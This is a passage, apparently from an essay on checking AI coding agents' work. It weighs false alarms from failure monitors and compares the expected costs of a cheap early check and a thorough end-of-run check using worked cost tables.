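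The harm from a false alarm depends on what the check does next. A scaffold that rejects a command as malformed sets the agent back one step, but a monitor that interrupts the agent's reasoning or ends the run can lose the developer a correct solution.

The clearest warning is a monitor that Vasudev and colleagues tested on question answering. It had an AUC of 0.94 but sharply lowered one model's success rate. The best version with 14 billion parameters had a slightly lower AUC, 0.93, than the original with 0.6 billion. The researchers attribute this to the limited variety of training data and argue that better prediction would help little anyway because the agents handled interruptions badly.

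When failures are rare, acting on a monitor's alarms can do more harm than good, even if the monitor catches most failures. *RESCUE* (2026) shows this with simulated robots, where an alarm stops the robot and resets the task. In one test, 13.7% of attempts failed and the monitor caught 88% of those failures. Resetting was worthwhile only if the monitor wrongly flagged no more than about 1% of good attempts. In another test, where 11.4% of attempts failed, the limit was 0.45%. The actual false-alarm rates were well above both limits, so it was better to leave the robot alone.

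The limit is so low partly because successful attempts outnumber failed ones by more than six to one. The alarms in the first test also came at step 133 on average, after the robot had done much of the work. A coding agent can often keep its edits after an interruption, but a reset robot loses its progress, so the limit may be higher for coding agents.

A scaffold can also stop too early in response to a good result. *Done, But Still Working* tested a rule that ends the run the first time the agent's own tests pass. The rule cut costs by 24% to 31% but lowered the success rate by up to 3.9 percentage points, because some agents would have gone on to improve their code. If a project's fixes are valuable, those lost successes could easily be worth more than the tokens saved.

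### Comparing an early check with an end check

Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that an early check is worth having, not that it should replace a later one.

Suppose 30% of an agent's runs are faulty, and a fault that every check misses costs $20. The developer can use a cheap check early in the run, a more thorough one at the end, or both.

| | Early check | End check |
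|---|---|---|
| Price per run | $0.01 | $0.20 |
| Faulty runs caught | 30% | 80% |
| Good runs wrongly flagged | 3% | 5% |
| Cost of a repair | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| Cost of a false alarm | $0.10 | $1.00 |

With these numbers, the early check is better in every respect except detection. It costs less to run, raises fewer false alarms and makes repairs ten times cheaper. The table uses the expected-cost formula from earlier, assuming that every repair works, that repaired runs still go through the end check, and that the two checks miss faults independently of each other.

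| Average cost per run | No check | Early only | End only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the checks | $0.00 | $0.01 | $0.20 | $0.21 |
| Repairs | $0.00 | $0.01 | $0.24 | $0.18 |
| False alarms | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| Escaped faults | $6.00 | $4.20 | $1.20 | $0.84 |
| Total | $6.00 | $4.22 | $1.68 | $1.27 |

It is best to use both the early check and the one at the end, but a developer who can use only one should choose the one at the end. It costs twenty times as much to run as the early check, and repairing the failures it catches costs ten times as much, but it lets through 6 faulty runs in 100 instead of 21.

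The assumed end check adds $1.00 to the average faulty run, $0.20 for the check and $0.80 for repairs. This is high compared with the costs in *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), which had agents correct rule violations in defective pull requests with and without an external checker. The checker and the extra work added $0.11 per change for Claude Sonnet 5.5, $0.24 for Haiku 4.5 and $0.82 for Fable 5.1. With the checker's findings, Sonnet repaired the code in 90% of runs, at an average of $0.17 per change. Violations that a checker can point to may be easier to repair than code that does the wrong thing.

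The example also assumes that an early false alarm costs only 10 cents. If each one cost more than about $19, adding the early check to the end check would no longer save money. A false alarm could cost that much if it ended the run and the developer lost a working fix worth $20.

If the early check catches only faults that the end check would also catch, using both costs $1.61 per run instead of $1.27. That is only $0.07 less than the $1.68 for the end check alone.

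Out of 100 runs, 30 are faulty and the early check catches nine. If the checks are independent, the end check catches 80% of the remaining 21, and about four faults escape. If the end check would have caught all nine anyway, six faults escape, the same number as with the end check alone. The early check still makes nine repairs cheaper, but this saves only a few cents per run. Most of its value in the original example came from catching faults that the end check would have missed.

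A developer choosing an early check should therefore ask which defects the end check cannot detect. Boehm and Basili found that reviews, analysis tools and tests catch different kinds of defects. They also asked whether a company that invests in several methods pays three times to remove the same defects, but they did not have the data to answer.

The early and end checks are likely to miss the same faults when both are based on the same misunderstanding. If the agent that took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling reviews its own plan early and writes its own tests at the end, the wrong feature will pass both checks. Asking the developer a question before the run would catch this mistake, even though it might find fewer faults overall than another round of tests. If the early check caught all the faults that the end check misses, using both would cost less than 50 cents per run.

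**When an escaped fault is cheap.** Finally, suppose the checks are independent again but an escaped fault costs $1 instead of $20.

| Cost of an escaped fault | No check | Early only | End only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $6.00 | $4.22 | $1.68 | $1.27 |
| $1 | $0.30 | $0.23 | $0.54 | $0.47 |

The early check alone is now best. The end check alone is worse than no check, because it costs 20 cents per run plus a dollar for each repair, while unchecked faults cost an average of 30 cents per run. With these numbers, adding the end check to the early one is worthwhile only when an escaped fault costs more than about $2.40.

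This partly reverses the traditional argument, in which a steep increase in repair cost is a reason to check early. In the first version of the example, an escaped fault costs 200 times as much as an early repair, the top of Boehm and Papaccio's range. This increase makes the thorough check at the end more valuable, because the early check misses 70% of the faults. When the increase is only tenfold, the cheap early check is enough.

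An error in a throwaway script might cost $1 to notice and undo, while one in billing code could easily cost more than $20. The developer can use the early check on both and pay for the end check only on the billing code.
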